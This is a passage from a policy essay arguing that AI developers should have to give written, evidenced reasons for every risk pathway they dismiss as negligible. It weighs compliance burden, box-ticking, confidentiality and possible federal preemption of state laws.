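DeepMind bases its thresholds on the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. A path that its staff consider minor never gets a threshold, and they don't have to publish their reasons. Once a model reaches a threshold, DeepMind reviews a safety case before release and, for some abilities, also before large-scale internal use. The developer in the invented example could comply with either company's framework if its own experts found the claim of "negligible" risk convincing.

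### The case for detailed duties and the case against

Of these rules, only the EU Code gives an outsider reasonable grounds to call the invented sentence a breach, and the developer could dispute even that. Legislators could fix this by requiring developers to give a written reason, with evidence, for every pathway they dismiss.

New York's legislators found that developers' voluntary disclosures were not consistent or sufficient, and that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective" ones. Voluntary disclosure also puts candid developers at a disadvantage. Anthropic attracts detailed criticism because it publishes its reasoning, while a competitor that writes only "negligible" gives its critics much less to work with. Requiring all developers to publish their reasoning would remove that competitor's advantage. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the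 EU Code already sets a minimum standard far beyond what the industry does.

The usual objection is the burden on developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, warn of an emerging patchwork of state rules. Davis Wright Tremaine, by contrast, considers the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says they together amount to a national standard. The texts mostly support Davis Wright Tremaine's view, apart from the Illinois audits. The writing would also take little work. Half a page on each of forty dismissed pathways comes to 20 pages, about a tenth of the length of Anthropic's August report. Gathering the evidence could take far more work, but a developer that has no evidence shouldn't call the pathway negligible.

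Box-ticking is a more serious worry. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the person who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, says that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety efforts. Staff who have to address forty pathways may write a plausible paragraph on each and spend less time on the two that matter. Reviewers would then have to find the weak paragraphs among the rest. Regulators can reduce this problem by asking for less where the margin is large, as nuclear regulators do when they accept a bounding estimate for a remote hazard. Requiring an explanation also interferes less than requiring a particular safeguard, because the developer remains free to reach any conclusion it can support.

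Developers also have good reasons for keeping some evidence secret. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A full explanation of why one route to a biological weapon is impractical might show an attacker which obstacle to work on. Developers can still write down reasons they shouldn't publish. In the EU, the full report goes to a regulator, and Anthropic now lets METR see nearly everything. A developer could publish "negligible, for reasons we have given to the regulator", so readers would know that a reason exists and who can check it.

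Developers might respond to stricter rules by writing less. An attorney general could call any published reason misleading, so a nervous company might omit minor pathways from its report entirely. A duty to justify dismissals therefore works only if developers must also list pathways, which no American state requires.

Congress may also override state laws before anyone tests them in court. thezvi describes a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The bill would have displaced much state law, and he did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing.
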